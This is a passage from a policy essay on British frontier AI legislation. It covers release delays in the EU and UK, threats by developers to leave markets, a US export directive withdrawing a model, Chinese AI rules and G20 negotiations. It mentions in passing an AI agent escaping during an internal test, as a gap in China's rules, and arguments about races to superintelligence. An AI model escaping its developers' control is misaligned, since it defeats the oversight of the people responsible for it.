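The best evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States.

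The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found. The main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data, and they found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build products on it as soon as Americans could. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in either market.

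Some well-known cases fit the same pattern:

| Product | What happened | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI suspended it for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | It reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the US and UK | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From September 2024, Meta's licence excluded users based in the EU | Mainly data protection |
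| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU users got it in March 2025, about five months after Americans | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the UK had fewer delays. The GovAI researchers think this is because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government can avoid some delays by explaining how a law applies before enforcing it.

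These findings are only a rough guide to how companies would respond to a frontier safety law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable only after the period the data cover. The researchers also relied on public sources to identify the cause of each delay, and companies may prefer to blame regulation for a product that wasn't ready. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" that regulation delays access to the latest models, a risk that has been real but modest on his figures.

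Companies sometimes respond to a foreign law by following it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that they do so when a market is too large to abandon and separate versions of a product would cost more than a single one. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumers worldwide.

Many duties on frontier AI developers are hard to confine to one country. A laboratory cannot protect its model weights from theft only for its European customers, and anyone in the world can read a safety framework published to satisfy California's SB 53. Britain already gets these benefits without a law of its own. But a company can send an incident report to California without telling the British government. A British statute could add most by requiring these reports, and sending the same report to Britain would take a company little extra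 effort.

### Whether a developer would leave

As an invented example, suppose a developer makes $400 million a year in Britain and a compulsory British safety test would cost it $20 million. The developer would pay for the test and stay. But if 30 other countries copied Britain and each demanded its own test, the tests would cost $620 million in total. The developer might then prefer to leave Britain, and lose $400 million, if that would discourage the others. If Britain accepted tests done for American or European regulators, it would add almost nothing to the developer's costs and set a much less worrying precedent.

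Companies do sometimes abandon part of a mid-sized market. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Google, which had threatened to do the same, agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could drop news because it earned little from it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to frontier models. Threats to leave are also easy to make and withdraw. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to go.

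Developers are more likely to delay a British release than to leave Britain. If Britain required a 30-day test, a developer could release its model elsewhere on time and in Britain a month later. Foreign attackers would then have the model before British defenders did. This is a good reason to hesitate over compulsory tests before release, though Parliament could reduce the problem by letting security teams at banks and hospitals use a model while testing continued. The objection doesn't apply to duties to report incidents, secure model weights or protect whistleblowers, because none of them would delay a release.

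Officials have a narrower fear, that creating a regulator would end AISI's early access to American models. That access is valuable; according to Constantin, AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Companies may share unreleased models with AISI partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help, but a company might still suspect that AISI's results would reach the regulator.

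A legal right to test any model intended for sale in Britain would be more secure than voluntary access, although a company that hands over a model unwillingly can be slow and unhelpful. If the fear of losing voluntary access can stop Parliament from legislating, developers already have a good deal of influence over British law.

### When Washington cuts off access

In June 2026 Britain lost access to a frontier model, although it had passed no AI law. Within three days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, an American export directive barred people outside the United States from using it, as the law firm DWF describes in *AI safety and sovereignty is the race to the swift*. Anthropic could not cleanly separate its American users from the rest, so it withdrew the model.

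The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent review of how losing access to frontier models would affect Britain's economy and security, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, objects that a few people increasingly decide who may use these models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

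The episode weakens Reynolds's argument, because it shows that avoiding regulation does not secure access. But it could also support him, because an American government that can cut off a model in three days could do so to punish a law it dislikes. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. His administration has also opposed frontier laws passed by American states, as CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU kept its access after passing the AI Act, but Britain has less to bargain with.

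Britain could try to become less dependent. Some peers want it to train its own language models, as Switzerland and Italy have. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, did not rule that out but said the priority was access to the best models. Researchers at the University of Surrey argue that, for a country with limited resources, basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection per pound than training an advanced model. If they are right, better defences would also make a month's delay in getting a new model less dangerous.

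### Rivalry with China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. People who claim that regulation hands China the lead often assume that its developers are free to do as they like. But a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers put at least 1,000 test questions to a model, which must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

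However, these rules are mainly about political control, and the first danger they list is content that threatens the state. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test. China's example shows that an AI industry can grow quickly under compulsory checks before release, but it does not show that Chinese laboratories face the duties that critics want for American ones.

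Writers concerned with safety tend to see the race itself as the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could get ahead by taking less care. In their model, the risk of disaster rose with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much each team knew about the others' progress, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

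Writers concerned with security disagree about whether a country can safely win a race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must keep a healthy lead, partly so that it has time to slow down for safety at the critical moment. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), doubted that any country could win safely, because its rivals would sabotage the project before letting it succeed. Both works nevertheless call for much stronger protection of model weights, since a thief could steal years of American work in a day. A law that compelled laboratories to protect their weights would help the United States against China and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

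The effect of other duties depends on whether they delay releases or slow research. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. A one-month test before each release would delay every model by a month, so the lead in released models would shrink to seven months and stay there. A rule that slowed research itself by a tenth would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in under seven years. Disclosure duties would hardly slow research. Opponents of regulation have a much better case against limits on training than against tests or reports.

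Chinese open-weight models do limit what any Western law can achieve. CEPS (2026), a European policy institute, points out that Chinese laboratories produce models close to the frontier with a fraction of the computing power American ones use, and with weaker safeguards. Restraint by American companies therefore protects people only until an open model catches up. That delay can still give defenders months to repair the flaws they find with a restricted model before criminals have anything as capable.

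### American, European and British leverage

The objection about China is strongest against American law, because the United States could lose its lead. The other two objections are weakest there, because most leading developers have their staff, computers and investors in the country and could not easily leave, and because the Fable directive showed how quickly the federal government can act on a model.

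The EU has little lead in AI to lose, and its market of about 450 million people is too valuable for most developers to give up. When it published its code of practice in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to it. The EU can therefore impose some duties that no other market does, if it accepts that some releases will occasionally be delayed.

Britain has hardly any frontier development outside Google DeepMind, so it has almost no lead over China to lose. It can regulate the main developers because they sell there, but with about 69 million people it has less power to insist on terms they dislike than a larger market would. A law that mostly repeated Californian and European duties, and gave British officials their own right to the information, would run little risk of driving developers away, much less than a unique British test that delayed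 every release.

Australia, which has less than half Britain's population, may soon provide better evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling their newest models there once the country's planned frontier AI law is in force, Reynolds's fear will be harder to defend.

### Agreement before legislation

Burnham's alternative is to seek international agreement first. In September he offered Britain as an honest broker between countries (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026), and on 30 November he set out a plan for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit. AISI would draft technical proposals and help developers with independent evaluations. Asked about an AI bill,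 he indicated that common principles should come first. The government has set no date for a bill.

One advantage of the plan is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could address the fear that some countries will restrain AI while others do not, which no British statute can do. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham also told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories had asked for intervention because they were worried about how fast AI was developing. Companies that want common rules are less likely to boycott a country that helps to write them.

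But G20 members decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. Even general language has been hard to agree on. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. An agreement in November 2027 would still need national laws to give it force, so legal duties in Britain might not begin until 2028 or later, at least four years after the manifesto. Burnham himself gave a reason for haste when he told MPs that there were more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

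If every government waits for a treaty before it legislates, negotiators will have little practical experience to draw on. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should deliver the 2024 promise now because the powerful systems it anticipated have arrived. There are precedents for going first. Sweden, Norway, Canada and the United States restricted aerosols containing CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s, before the world agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The early laws did not prevent the treaty, though they may not have caused it, and manufacturers that already faced limits at home had a reason to want the same limits for their competitors.

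Burnham has kept the option of acting before the talks end, and Parliament could pass a statute in two stages rather than choose between a full law now and none until 2028. Duties to report incidents and share safety evidence would begin at once. Compulsory testing before release would begin only when the United States or the EU adopted an equivalent, so that a developer could not avoid it by releasing its model in Britain last.
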